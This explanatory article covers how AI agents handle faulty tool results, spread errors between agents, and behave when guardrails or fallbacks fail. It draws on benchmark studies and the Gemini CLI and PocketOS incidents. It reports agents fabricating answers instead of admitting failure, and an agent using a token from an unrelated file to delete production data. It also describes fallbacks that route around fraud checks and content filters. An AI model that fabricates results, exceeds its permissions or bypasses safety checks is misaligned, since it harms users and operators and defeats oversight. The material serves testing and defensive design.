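Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without written reasoning, so that each agent issued its next action directly. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall, and from 38 to 52 percent on partial data. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5 percent, while honest failures fell from 37.1 to about 29 percent, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Written reasoning apparently didn't help agents find the right answer, but it made them more likely to admit when they hadn't found one.

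Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which think in a separate phase before they respond, with ordinary versions from the same families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning versions treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

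The two studies compare different things. Kaynar and colleagues took written reasoning away from agents that normally use it, leaving them no other way to do it, and fabrication increased. Kraishan's ordinary models could still write between calls, and their prompt told them to work step by step. The reasoning versions, which had up to 2,048 additional tokens for thinking, were no better at noticing wrong results.

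The studies also scored agents at different points, as Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, whereas Kraishan looked at what the agent wrote straight after the faulty result. An agent that noticed something odd but didn't write about it counted as not noticing. This may have penalized reasoning models if they checked the result in the thinking phase. Most of the paired trials involved loud faults, so the 9.3 points don't describe quiet faults alone.

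The results also call for caution because they differ so much between model families. The rate at which models noticed faults fell by 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither study shows that reasoning raised the share of tasks completed correctly, so a shop shouldn't assume that a model's reasoning version is safer. It can run the same quiet faults with thinking on and off, and compare wrong refunds as well as completed ones.

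### Recovering from an unannounced fault

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task appears once without a fault and once with each of four faults, making 2,000 test cases, and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on all of them. Each fault was either an explicit error or a well-formed wrong output, and affected either only the first call to a tool or every call to it. A model recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, took another route around a permanent one, or stopped sensibly when there was no other route.

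| Average recovery rate | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Well-formed wrong output | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The prompt in these runs had already warned the models that tools might fail. The left-hand column is more striking because repeating the call once would have fixed both faults. Models repeated the call when they saw an error, but usually didn't when they saw a plausible value.

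Without the warning, the results were worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0 percent of tasks on clean runs, 49.0 percent with a one-off error and 5.8 percent with a one-off wrong output. Wrong outputs did far more damage here than in Kraishan's trials, where altered values hardly changed the final state. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. ToolMaze chains its tools, so a wrong output becomes the next tool's input, whereas many of Kraishan's wrong values may have affected only what the agent reported.

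Among the six open-weight models, recovery improved less with size than ordinary task success did, gaining 4.88 points for each tenfold increase in size compared with 17.85. Six models from several companies are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training, so this pattern still needs checking. The top of the ranking also needs some caution, because Zhu and colleagues generated the tasks with the same two models that came first and second, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

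Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark called ToolBench-X, in which each of the 1,106 tasks can still be solved after the fault. Twelve models took part. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 percent. Success varied widely with the type of fault:

| Fault | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The value arrives with a unit attached or inside another field | 58% |
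| Specification drift | The tool's fields or units no longer match its documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools disagree, or one result is incomplete | 32% |
| Invocation error | Software on the way to the tool drops or changes an argument | 26% |

Models did worse with timeouts than with drifting output. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because output drift changes only the form of the reply. The reply still contains the right value, which the model has to extract but doesn't have to doubt. The tasks also differ between the rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the fault.

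The fault in the last row is easy to overlook because the tool itself may work correctly. If something between the parser and the order API shortens order number 7731 to 773, the API returns a complete, current and correct record of somebody else's order. The assistant can catch this by comparing the order number in the reply with the one it asked for. A tester can check whether it does so by altering the request instead of the response.

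Tian and colleagues then tested whether agents failed because they couldn't identify the problem or because they ran out of attempts. On 200 of the tasks, five models got a second chance after failing. Ten more rounds of interaction raised their success rates by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short note describing what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0 percent with the note and 52.0 percent with the extra rounds. The note reveals part of the solution, so some of its benefit may come from narrowing the search. Still, the models could complete most of the failed tasks once they knew what the problem was.

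In another comparison on reasoning from the same benchmark, Qwen-3.5-35B solved 41.9 percent of tasks with its thinking phase and 37.2 percent without it. Every run in that comparison had a fault, so the gain could reflect better general problem-solving rather than better handling of faults.

### When the surprising value is right

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result because it looks odd. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested for this with 750 questions in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The tool's answer, such as a share price, deliberately differed from the value a model would probably remember from training. The model had to call the tool and use what it returned. Another 250 questions tested whether models called a tool when they didn't need one.

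Grok-4.3 did best of 19 models, handling 86.3 percent of the 750 questions correctly. It failed mostly by never calling the tool (11.8 percent of questions), and rarely by calling it and then ignoring the result (1.7 percent). Apart from two Llama 3.1 models, none ignored more than about 5.5 percent of results. The smaller Llama model ignored 30.4 percent, and the larger one called a tool on 78 percent of the questions that needed none. Both are from 2024, so those failures are weak evidence about current models.

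The low rates for the other models fit the rest of the evidence, since a model that rarely overrides a surprising value will rarely override a wrong one. They also show why neither kind of test is enough by itself. An agent could score well on ToolFailBench by accepting every tool result, while an agent that objected to every unexpected value would do well in Kraishan's trials on wrong values and badly on Soni's questions.

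A tester can pair cases so that an assistant can't pass both by always believing the order record or always believing the customer. In both runs, the customer asks for 48 dollars and the order record shows 84. In the first run the record is right, because she bought the larger kettle, and the payment history also shows 84. In the second the tester has altered the record, and the payment history shows 48. If the assistant always believes the record, it pays 36 dollars too much in the second run. If it always believes the customer, it pays 36 dollars too little in the first, and it would also accept any figure a dishonest customer gave. The assistant needs to look up the payment history to have a sound basis for the right amount in both runs.

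## How one bad result spreads to later steps and other agents

If the refund assistant relies on the altered order record without checking the payment history, every later step uses the wrong price. The assistant requests a refund of $84, the fraud check approves it, the refund API pays it, and a read-back confirms that the shop paid $84. Each step is correct given the one before it. The checks compare the payment with the request, but none compares the request with what the customer paid.

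Such an error also becomes harder to detect as it spreads. At first the wrong price is in a single reply from the order API. A few steps later it is also in the refund request, the approval and the ledger. An agent that then checks the price against those three records may find that they agree, because they all copied it from the same reply.

### The missing folder in the Gemini CLI case

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI, a text-based agent that runs commands on a user's computer, had destroyed his files. According to Slashdot, Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, not a developer, and was experimenting with AI coding tools.

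Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. The account below draws on WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and on a Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on frontpage.

| Step | Command or event | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent points out that it can't rename the folder it is in, and proposes creating the new folder and moving the files | A sensible plan |
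| 2 | `mkdir`, to create the new folder next to the current one | Probably no folder, but the agent continues as if there were one |
| 3 | `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, to move the files there | The files leave the old folder, but its subfolders stay |
| 4 | Further commands to move the subfolders one by one | The agent finds the old folder empty |
| 5 | Gupta can't find the new folder and asks the agent to undo the changes | The agent can't find the files to move them back |
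| 6 | The agent states that it has lost the data | Gupta recovers nothing |

Steps 3 and 4 would have been routine if the new folder had existed. The agent saw that the subfolders hadn't moved, but it issued more move commands instead of checking where the files had gone.

The account of the commands, their order and the missing files comes from Gupta's record of the session. Two incident listings cover the case, but neither is independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and qualifies the main claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly". The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) comes from a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news reports.

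The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. After the files were missing, the agent guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Gupta's post gives a fuller explanation, in which Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new file name. Each file then took that name and overwrote the one before, so only the last survived. Gupta added that he knew almost nothing about these Windows commands and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

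Several commenters disputed the explanation. One pointed out that overwriting would have left a file called `anuraag_xyz project`, but the session showed no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. Others suspected the agent's restrictions, because the new folder was outside the area the agent could access. None of them is identifiable, and they contradict each other on how `move` behaves. Repeating the commands on disposable files, with the same versions of Windows and Gemini CLI, would be a better test.

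Listing the new folder after step 2, before moving anything, would have stopped the sequence under either explanation. The listing would have returned an error if `mkdir` had failed or if the folder existed but the agent couldn't access it, and lack of access is also a good reason not to move files there. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's analysis identified the same missing check. Ending the destination in a backslash would also have helped. A commenter showed that Windows then refuses to move a file to a missing folder and reports an error instead of failing silently.

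### The odds over fifty steps

A long task gives a wrong result many chances to get in. If a share q of results is quietly wrong, and the agent fails to notice a share u of those, the chance of accepting at least one wrong result in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − q × u)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1 percent of results are wrong without raising an error and that 41 percent of those go unnoticed, as in Kraishan's trials with altered values. The chance of accepting a wrong result at any one step is then 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.0041. The chance of accepting none in 50 steps is 0.9959⁵⁰, or about 0.81, so P, the chance of accepting at least one, is about 19 percent. If some of the apparent detections in those trials were false alarms, the unnoticed share is closer to 56 percent.

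| Steps in the task | P if 41% go unnoticed | P if 56% go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 5% |
| 50 | 19% | 24% |
| 200 | 56% | 67% |

The 1 percent is an assumption, which a shop would have to replace with its own error rate. The 41 percent is also uncertain, and the confidence interval around Kraishan's detection rate puts the 50-step figure between 13 and 24 percent.

The formula also assumes that a wrong result at one step doesn't change the chance of a wrong or unnoticed result at another, but real faults often come in groups. Suppose a stale cache affects one task in 100 and makes all 50 of that task's results wrong. On average, 1 percent of results are still wrong, but only 1 percent of tasks contain a wrong result, compared with 39 percent if the errors were independent. The errors in those few tasks are much harder to detect, because a second lookup returns the same stale value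 and seems to confirm the first.

Detection may not be independent either. An agent might notice every missing field but miss every changed amount. Its average detection rate could look reasonable, but it would have a 39 percent chance of accepting at least one wrong amount in a task of 50 price lookups.

Accepting a wrong result doesn't always lead to a wrong outcome. The agent may never use the value, or a later step may expose the error. The formula therefore estimates how often the agent accepts a wrong result, and a tester has to measure separately how often doing so leads to a wrong outcome.

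### Four routes between agents

Suppose the shop now splits the refund assistant into an order agent, which investigates the complaint, and a payment agent, which issues the refund. The payment agent receives a message about the order record instead of the record itself, so an error can also arise in the handoff.

| Route | What the order agent had | What the payment agent receives |
|---|---|---|
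| A summary drops the uncertainty | "Probably 84 dollars, but the payment history didn't load" | "Price: 84 dollars" |
| A handoff omits a failed step | The search for earlier refunds timed out | "Order checked, refund due" |
| Shared memory preserves an old error | A wrong price from a lookup last week | A saved note with the price but no date or source |
| The receiver trusts a colleague | A price from one unconfirmed lookup | "The order agent has verified 84 dollars" |

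In the first two rows, the order agent had the information that would have stopped the payment but left it out of the message. To recover it, even a more careful payment agent has to check the payment history or repeat the failed search.

Shared memory lets an error persist after the task that produced it ends. Correcting the order database doesn't correct a note that an agent saved earlier. If agents can save customers' own words as notes, a customer may also be able to introduce a false premise without any fault in the order API.

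An error can spread by the last route even when the payment agent has the tools to check the price. Another agent presents the price as a conclusion, often with the word "verified", while the order API returns it as data. The handoff contract should therefore specify which claims the receiver must check again, regardless of the source.

### MAS-FIRE: fifteen faults in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected faults into systems of cooperating agents by changing the agents' instructions, rewriting messages in transit, and misdirecting or duplicating messages. The 15 fault types cover most of the routes above. One removes essential details from a plan, and another deletes earlier conversation. A third, which they call hallucination, replaces facts, invents reasoning steps or removes words such as "likely". Because they grouped these changes together, the results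 don't show how much harm comes from removing expressions of uncertainty alone.

The tests covered three systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes programming work through a fixed sequence of agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved in a clean run that the system also solved with the fault present.

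| System and fault | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, unworkable plan | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| MetaGPT, hallucination | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| Table-Critic, agent with conflicting roles | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Table-Critic, judge told to trust its colleague | 6.3% | 70.6% |

MetaGPT kept more than 90 percent of its successes when the injector removed details from a plan, while Camel kept about 67 percent. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where later agents can find the missing details. But MetaGPT did much worse when a message contained false information. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar contrast between unavailable and misleading tool results.

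In the test in the last row, Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction, and DeepSeek-V3 often didn't. The test therefore measures how readily a model follows a bad instruction more than any natural tendency to trust, so it isn't good evidence that better models trust other agents too much. For a shop, the more useful result is that one sentence in an agent's instructions can disable a check that otherwise works. The same fault reduced MetaGPT's score to zero.

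Jia and colleagues conclude that systems with a correction loop withstand faults better than fixed sequences. That is plausible, but MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the task. A fairer test would run the same set of tasks with the judge switched on and off.

Each task ran only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs may also explain part of Camel's fall to 67 percent. On clean runs, Camel solved 38 percent of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

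### MA-Mesh: agents that review and replace each other

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tried to stop errors from spreading by placing a proxy around each agent. The proxy checks other agents' work against criteria for their roles and requests a new version if it finds a problem. If an agent keeps failing or doesn't respond in time, a separate supervising agent replaces it with a new one.

They compared this with several other designs, including C+I, which adds one agent to challenge messages and another to inspect them. Each design used GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, and ran three times. In one condition, the injector replaced, deleted or shuffled words in an agent's output before the other agents received it. In the harshest condition, it also corrupted instructions and shut agents down at random. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

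| Benchmark | Design | Clean | Altered output | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | C+I | 68.1% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| Desktop software | MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |
| Web software | C+I | 45.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Web software | MA-Mesh | 59.7% | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| Tool use (GAIA) | C+I | 30.1% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Tool use (GAIA) | MA-Mesh | 32.7% | 29.1% | 24.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | C+I | 65.2% | 51.7% | 16.3% |
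| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | MA-Mesh | 67.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |

On web software with altered output, both designs identified 75 percent of the affected agents, but MA-Mesh completed almost four times as many tasks, so detection alone doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues argue that C+I also flags output that is still usable. Their measure can't show this directly because it doesn't count false alarms, so an inspector that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

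When Lee and colleagues removed parts of MA-Mesh under the harshest condition, success on web software fell from 49.8 percent to 17.6 percent without peer review, and to 4.1 percent without replacement. Replacement probably mattered more because the injector was shutting agents down, and review can't restore a missing agent. Peer review might matter more in a system whose main problem is wrong prices.

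Shuffled words are also easier to spot than a plausible wrong value, such as 84 in place of 48. A separate test comes closer to that kind of error, because a malicious agent wrote misleading output to steer the others. MA-Mesh identified only 56 percent of the affected agents on desktop software and 60 percent on web software. It still completed 52.1 percent of desktop tasks and 44.4 percent of web tasks, while C+I completed about 4 percent of each.

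Using a stronger model as the reviewer also helps. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced the small model only in the proxies, the success rate on desktop software with altered output rose from 67.9 to 85.8 percent. That is higher than the original system's 75.3 percent on clean runs, so some of the gain must come from correcting the agents' ordinary mistakes.

Replacing an agent can cause duplicate refunds, a risk these benchmarks don't test because none of them involves payments. If the payment agent issues a refund and then fails to respond in time, its replacement receives the same role and request, and may pay again unless it reuses the idempotency key stored with the refund. A shop that adopts this design should test for this by shutting down the payment agent just after it issues a refund and counting the refunds in the ledger. Lee and colleagues also assume that the proxies and the supervising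 agent never fail, so the shop would have to test those failures separately.

### Tracing one corrupted message

To see how an error spreads, the tester changes one message and traces the effects through the rest of the run. This is easier if the new value is distinctive but believable. For example, if a kettle once cost 51.35 dollars, the tester can put that old price into an order agent's message and search for it in every later message, tool call, saved note and ledger entry.

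A text search for the wrong price, 51.35, won't find values calculated from it, such as 41.08 if the shop deducts 20 percent for a missing box. The tester therefore also compares each later step with the matching step in several clean runs. Deleted information leaves nothing to search for, so the tester has to define in advance which actions that information should have prevented. For example, if the injector removes the sentence about the failed search for earlier refunds, any payment before a new search counts as use of the faulty message.

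For each run, the tester counts the steps from the altered message until any component treats the value as doubtful, and the steps until the first irreversible action that relies on it. Four invented runs show why both numbers matter:

| Run | Steps to detection | Steps to payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No payment | Stopped in time |
| B | 6 | 4 | Detected after the money had gone |
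| C | Never | 5 | Wrong payment, undetected |
| D | Never | No payment | No harm, but no detection either |

The average time to detection is four steps, but this covers only runs A and B and leaves out the undetected payment in run C. A more informative measure is the share of runs in which the payment came before detection or without it, which here is two out of four. In the Gemini CLI case, the irreversible action apparently came one command after the fault, and it was Gupta who noticed that the folder was missing.

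The same setup can measure how much the sender matters. The tester keeps everything else the same and gives the payment agent the wrong price in three ways: as a reply from the order API, as a message from the order agent, and as the same message with the word "unverified" added. If the payment agent checks the API's reply more often than the order agent's message, the difference is the effect of trusting the order agent.

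Detecting an error doesn't mean that the correction reaches every copy. Jia and colleagues record three quantities for this purpose:

- O = runs in which the system responds to the fault ÷ all runs with the fault
- L = runs in which that response corrects the fault ÷ runs in which the system responds
- S = runs that end in success ÷ runs in which the system responds

Suppose the agents respond to the wrong price in 60 runs out of 100, correct it in 45 and complete the right refund in 30. Then O is 60/100 = 0.6, L is 45/60 = 0.75 and S is 30/60 = 0.5. In at least 15 runs, the agents corrected the price but the refund was still wrong, perhaps because the payment agent had copied the old price before the order agent fixed its own record.

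Shared memory needs a test that continues after the first conversation ends. The tester switches the fault off, restores the order database and opens a new conversation about the same kettle, but leaves the agents' saved notes in place. If the payment agent still proposes 51.35 dollars, the error has persisted in memory. Resetting everything between runs is right for most other tests, but here it would hide the error.

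## Fallbacks that remove a check or add authority

A refund can go wrong even when every message between the components is accurate. If part of the refund assistant fails, its software may switch to a fallback that skips the fraud check or uses a login with wider permissions than usual. The run looks like a successful recovery because the customer gets her money and nobody sees an error.

### Six kinds of fallback

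Each fallback below starts with an ordinary fault that nobody intended.

| Fallback | Harmless trigger | Unsafe result |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | The customer database is slow, so the code sets her number of past refunds to 0 | The fraud check approves someone who has claimed ten refunds this month |
| Cached data | The order database is down for maintenance, so the assistant reads last night's copy | The copy lacks a refund paid this morning, and the shop pays again |
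| Substitute model | The usual model's provider returns "too many requests" | The new model runs without the guardrail that screened the old one |
| Skipped guardrail | The fraud check restarts after an update and times out | An unscreened payment |
| Broader credential | The refund login expires overnight, so the code uses an administrator's login | The API accepts a refund above the shop's 500-dollar limit |
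| Improvised workaround | The refund API rejects a call, and the agent finds a tool that issues gift cards | The customer receives a gift card that never went through the fraud check |

A tester can find the first five by reading the code and its settings, but can't find improvised workarounds this way because an agent comes up with them during a run.

The default value is probably the easiest fallback to overlook. The fraud check runs, logs an approval and appears in the trace as usual, but it has used an empty history. The number 0 can mean either "no past refunds" or "the lookup failed". If the code passes `null` after a failed lookup, the fraud check can distinguish the two cases and hold the refund.

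### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, writes that the company almost never uses fallbacks in its own services. He uses "fallback" to mean a different mechanism that achieves the same result, whereas failover repeats the work on another copy of the same system. Moving the refund assistant to a second server with the same model is therefore failover, while moving it to a different model is a fallback.

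His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't handle the traffic, so each web server got a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a server's cache failed, the code queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses stopped too, because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the web pages would only have lost their shipping speeds.

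The defect stayed hidden because the fallback code rarely ran. Switching off one cache in a test wouldn't have exposed it, since it caused trouble only when many machines failed together. Gabrielson also finds the reasoning behind the fallback illogical, because the team had added the cache when the database couldn't take direct queries, then wrote a fallback that relied on them. If a backup were as good as the normal path, the system would use it all the time, so a fallback is usually worse in some way. The refund assistant's fallback, for example, may skip a check.

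The evidence for a general rule is limited. Gabrielson writes from long experience that fallbacks tend to widen failures and lengthen recovery, but he describes one major outage and doesn't count the fallbacks that worked, which attract little attention.

Degrading gracefully, which means continuing with reduced service, can also be a good choice. With Netflix's bookmark fallback, viewers lose only their place in a video. Gabrielson accepts that an airport needs whiteboards when its display boards fail, although staff may write the wrong gate on them. In his own example, a page without shipping speeds would have been much better than no page. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Leaving out a feature is usually safer than trying to supply it another way. For the refund assistant, that means recording the complaint, telling the customer that the refund is pending,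 and paying nothing yet.

Amazon prefers to remove the need for a fallback. For example, it sends its servers fresh credentials in advance, and these credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short failure of the credential service does no harm. The shop could likewise renew the refund login well before it expires, and would then have no reason to use the administrator's login.

When a fallback is essential, Amazon runs it in production as often as possible. This works for cached order records, which the shop could regularly compare with the live ones, but not for a fallback that skips the fraud check, because every run would mean paying unscreened refunds.

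### Failing open or closed

Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* documents Acteon, a gateway that can ask a language model to approve or block actions. Early versions failed open, allowing the action when the model gave no usable answer. A later release changed the default to blocking it. Penserai argues that operators who switch on a safety check expect the action to stop if the check can't run. An attacker who can force timeouts could also get past a check that fails open. Penserai still recommends failing open where blocking an action would do more harm than missing a check, as with an advisory check on internal messages.

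A shop can make a rough version of that comparison. Suppose that 2 percent of refund requests are fraudulent, the average refund is 48 dollars, and the fraud check normally catches all the fraud. Letting a request through unscreened then costs

0.02 × 48 dollars = 0.96 dollars on average.

If delaying a refund costs the shop less than 96 cents in complaints and lost business, failing closed is cheaper. The calculation probably understates the risk of failing open, because the share of fraudulent requests may rise once people learn that the check is down. An average also hides occasional very large payments.

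Failing closed makes a service less available, because a guardrail outage can now stop the whole service. Suppose a refund needs the model, the refund API and the fraud check, and each works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three are working at once 0.999³, or 99.7 percent, of the time. Adding two equally reliable guardrails that fail closed reduces this to 0.999⁵, or 99.5 percent, and raises the expected downtime over a 30-day month from 2.2 to 3.6 hours.

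Recovery can take longer than the outage. If the shop receives 500 refund requests an hour and the fraud check is down for two hours, 1,000 requests are waiting when the check comes back. Staff who review 40 an hour would need 25 hours to clear them. Sending all 1,000 through the fraud check at once would be faster, but it could overload the check, much as the web servers overloaded Amazon's database. A test should create a backlog, restore the check and measure how long the last customer waits.

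Detailed public reports of outages caused by an AI guardrail failing closed are hard to find, so it isn't clear how often this happens. Companies may describe such an event only as an API outage.

### What guardrails do when they can't run

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, has a built-in filter for content such as hate speech and violence. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns status code 200. A prompt that the filter blocks returns error 400. Another Microsoft page says that requesting a guardrail that doesn't exist also returns an error. A client that only watches for failed requests would therefore notice a misspelled guardrail name but miss a filter outage.

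The only sign of the outage is an error object in the API response, in a field called `content_filter_results`. Microsoft tells developers to check for it. That check would have missed the error reported in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a post on Microsoft's forum by henry_coding101 (2025). The error was in a field called `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", and `content_filter_results` was empty. The user had put a Cantonese term for self-harm on a blocklist. The list blocked the term in prompts, but a model's answer that contained it several times came back unfiltered and otherwise looked normal.

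An older edition of Microsoft's documentation, *Content filtering*, used the name without the "s". One post from January 2025 can't show how often this happened or whether it still does, but it illustrates why code should look for a verdict instead of the absence of an error. For every category that matters, the shop can require `"filtered": false` and treat anything else as unscreened. This works only if the reply includes the filter's details, which some replies that pass the filter omit.

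Some gateways let the operator choose what happens when a guardrail fails. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, supports guardrails with opposite defaults. The guardrail in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open by default, letting traffic through unchecked, while the one in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* fails closed, blocking it. A third, from Fiddler, fails open or closed depending on which part fails.

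| Guardrail | Failure | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter | Filter down or too slow | Request completes unfiltered |
| Gray Swan Cygnal | Timeout, error or unusable score | Request proceeds |
| Vigil Guard | Service unreachable | Request fails |
| Acteon | Timeout, error or unreadable answer | Action blocked |
| Fiddler | Server unreachable | Request blocked |
| Fiddler | Server responds, but an internal check fails | Request proceeds |

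Fiddler's server fails closed when it is disconnected, but not when it is running and one of its internal checks times out. A tester who only disconnects the server will miss the second case and may conclude that it always fails closed.

Cygnal scores each message from 0 to 1 for likely policy violations. LiteLLM treats a missing score, a score written as text or a `NaN` as a failed check, which avoids the error of comparing `NaN` with a limit. But by default, LiteLLM lets the request proceed after a failed check, so an invalid score has the same effect as a passing one unless the operator changes the setting.

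Failing open may still leave the service too slow to use. LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for Cygnal by default, and the recommended setup checks both the input and the output of each model call. If Cygnal hangs, each call could take a minute longer. A refund that needs three model calls could take three extra minutes, with none of the calls screened.

The names of settings can mislead. Mend's *Error handling* uses "fail-safe" for a default in which a broken guardrail doesn't stop the request. In Cloudflare's guardrails, an operator can set a category of harmful content to "flag", which records matches but also makes the category fail open if the checking model doesn't respond.

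Status codes and verdicts can mislead too. A guardrail for the gateway Apache APISIX returns status 200 by default even when it blocks a request. Sample code from NeuralTrust fails open by returning the verdict "allow" and an empty list of findings, which a caller could easily mistake for a clean scan. A test therefore needs to establish separately whether the check ran, what verdict it returned, and whether the request went ahead.

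Monitoring can also miss a check that fails open. Suppose the fraud check normally rejects 20 of 1,000 refunds an hour, and then half its calls start to time out. It now rejects about 10, so a chart of rejections seems to show less fraud, but 500 refunds an hour are going through unscreened. Penserai therefore recommends alerting first on the guardrail's errors and treats the share of rejected actions as a secondary signal.

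### What a substitute model changes

When a model call still fails after retries, LiteLLM can send the request to a different model. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* allows separate substitute models for prompts that are too long, requests that break a provider's content policy, and all other errors.

The content-policy fallback deliberately retries a message with another model after a safety rejection. This is useful when the first provider's filter makes a mistake. For example, a customer might write that her kettle exploded and burned her arm, and the filter might mistake the complaint for violent content. But the fallback also sends messages that the filter rightly rejected to a model that may accept them. A shop that uses it needs its own input check that applies to both models, so that a provider's rejection can't cause a message to skip the check.

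A substitute model may also lack information that the first model had. Some providers return a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and the calling software sends it back on the next turn. Another provider can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it. Depending on the format, this leaves either a readable summary of the reasoning or nothing.

Suppose the refund assistant's first model noted in its reasoning that 84 dollars seemed too much for this kettle and that it should check the payment history. If the provider then fails, the substitute model receives the order record showing 84 dollars, but may not receive the reasoning that the amount could be wrong. The same kind of information is lost when an order agent's summary drops the word "probably", but here the gateway causes the loss.

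Several other differences matter for refunds:

- **Context length.** The substitute may accept less text. The request may then fail, or other software may shorten the conversation and cut out the shop's instructions or an earlier refund. LiteLLM compares prompts with a model's limit in advance only if the operator switches this on.
- **Tool-call format.** Models write tool calls in different ways, which is why vLLM has a separate parser for Qwen3-Coder. A substitute needs a parser that can read its calls.
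- **Schema enforcement.** Anthropic's grammar doesn't enforce maximum values. If the shop relied on another provider to enforce its 500-dollar limit, the limit could disappear with the switch. It belongs in the shop's own code.
- **Partial replies.** If the first model fails while streaming a tool call, the parser must discard the fragment before it reads the substitute's version. LiteLLM warns against assuming that a fallback can restart a partly delivered reply without the caller noticing.

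Guardrails may not run when a request falls back to another model. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* covers AISIX, a gateway that can group several models under one name. A guardrail attached to one member runs when a caller requests that model directly, but not when the group passes traffic to it. A tester who calls the fallback model by name would therefore see the guardrail working, even though it won't run in a real fallback. API7 advises attaching the guardrail to the whole group.

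Microsoft says that on its Foundry platform, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail, and tool calls go unscanned unless the agent's guardrail covers them. If the shop's fallback switches from one agent to another, checking the two models' settings won't show what the second agent screens.

A failure shouldn't give a caller access to something the caller couldn't request directly, so the caller's permission to use the substitute also needs checking. A test in a copy of LiteLLM's code on Kvant creates a key that permits one model, forces a fallback to another, and passes only if the request fails.

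### PocketOS and the token in another file

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted much of its production data, the live data its customers use. The story comes from an account that the founder, Jer Crane, published on X. The sequence below follows heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, with technical details from AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a reposted trade-press article.

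1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.
3. The deletion required a token, a secret string that works as a login. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it permitted every operation in Railway's API.
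5. The agent sent a single deletion request. The API asked for no confirmation, and production data disappeared.
6. Railway's backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The latest backup elsewhere was three months old.

According to Crane, the incident took nine seconds. PocketOS restored the old backup and began to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The deleted data was recovered after both articles were published.

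When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The request itself and the token's permissions are better evidence. The agent's instructions didn't prevent the deletion. The articles also differ on whether the instructions prohibited all destructive commands or only those in Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

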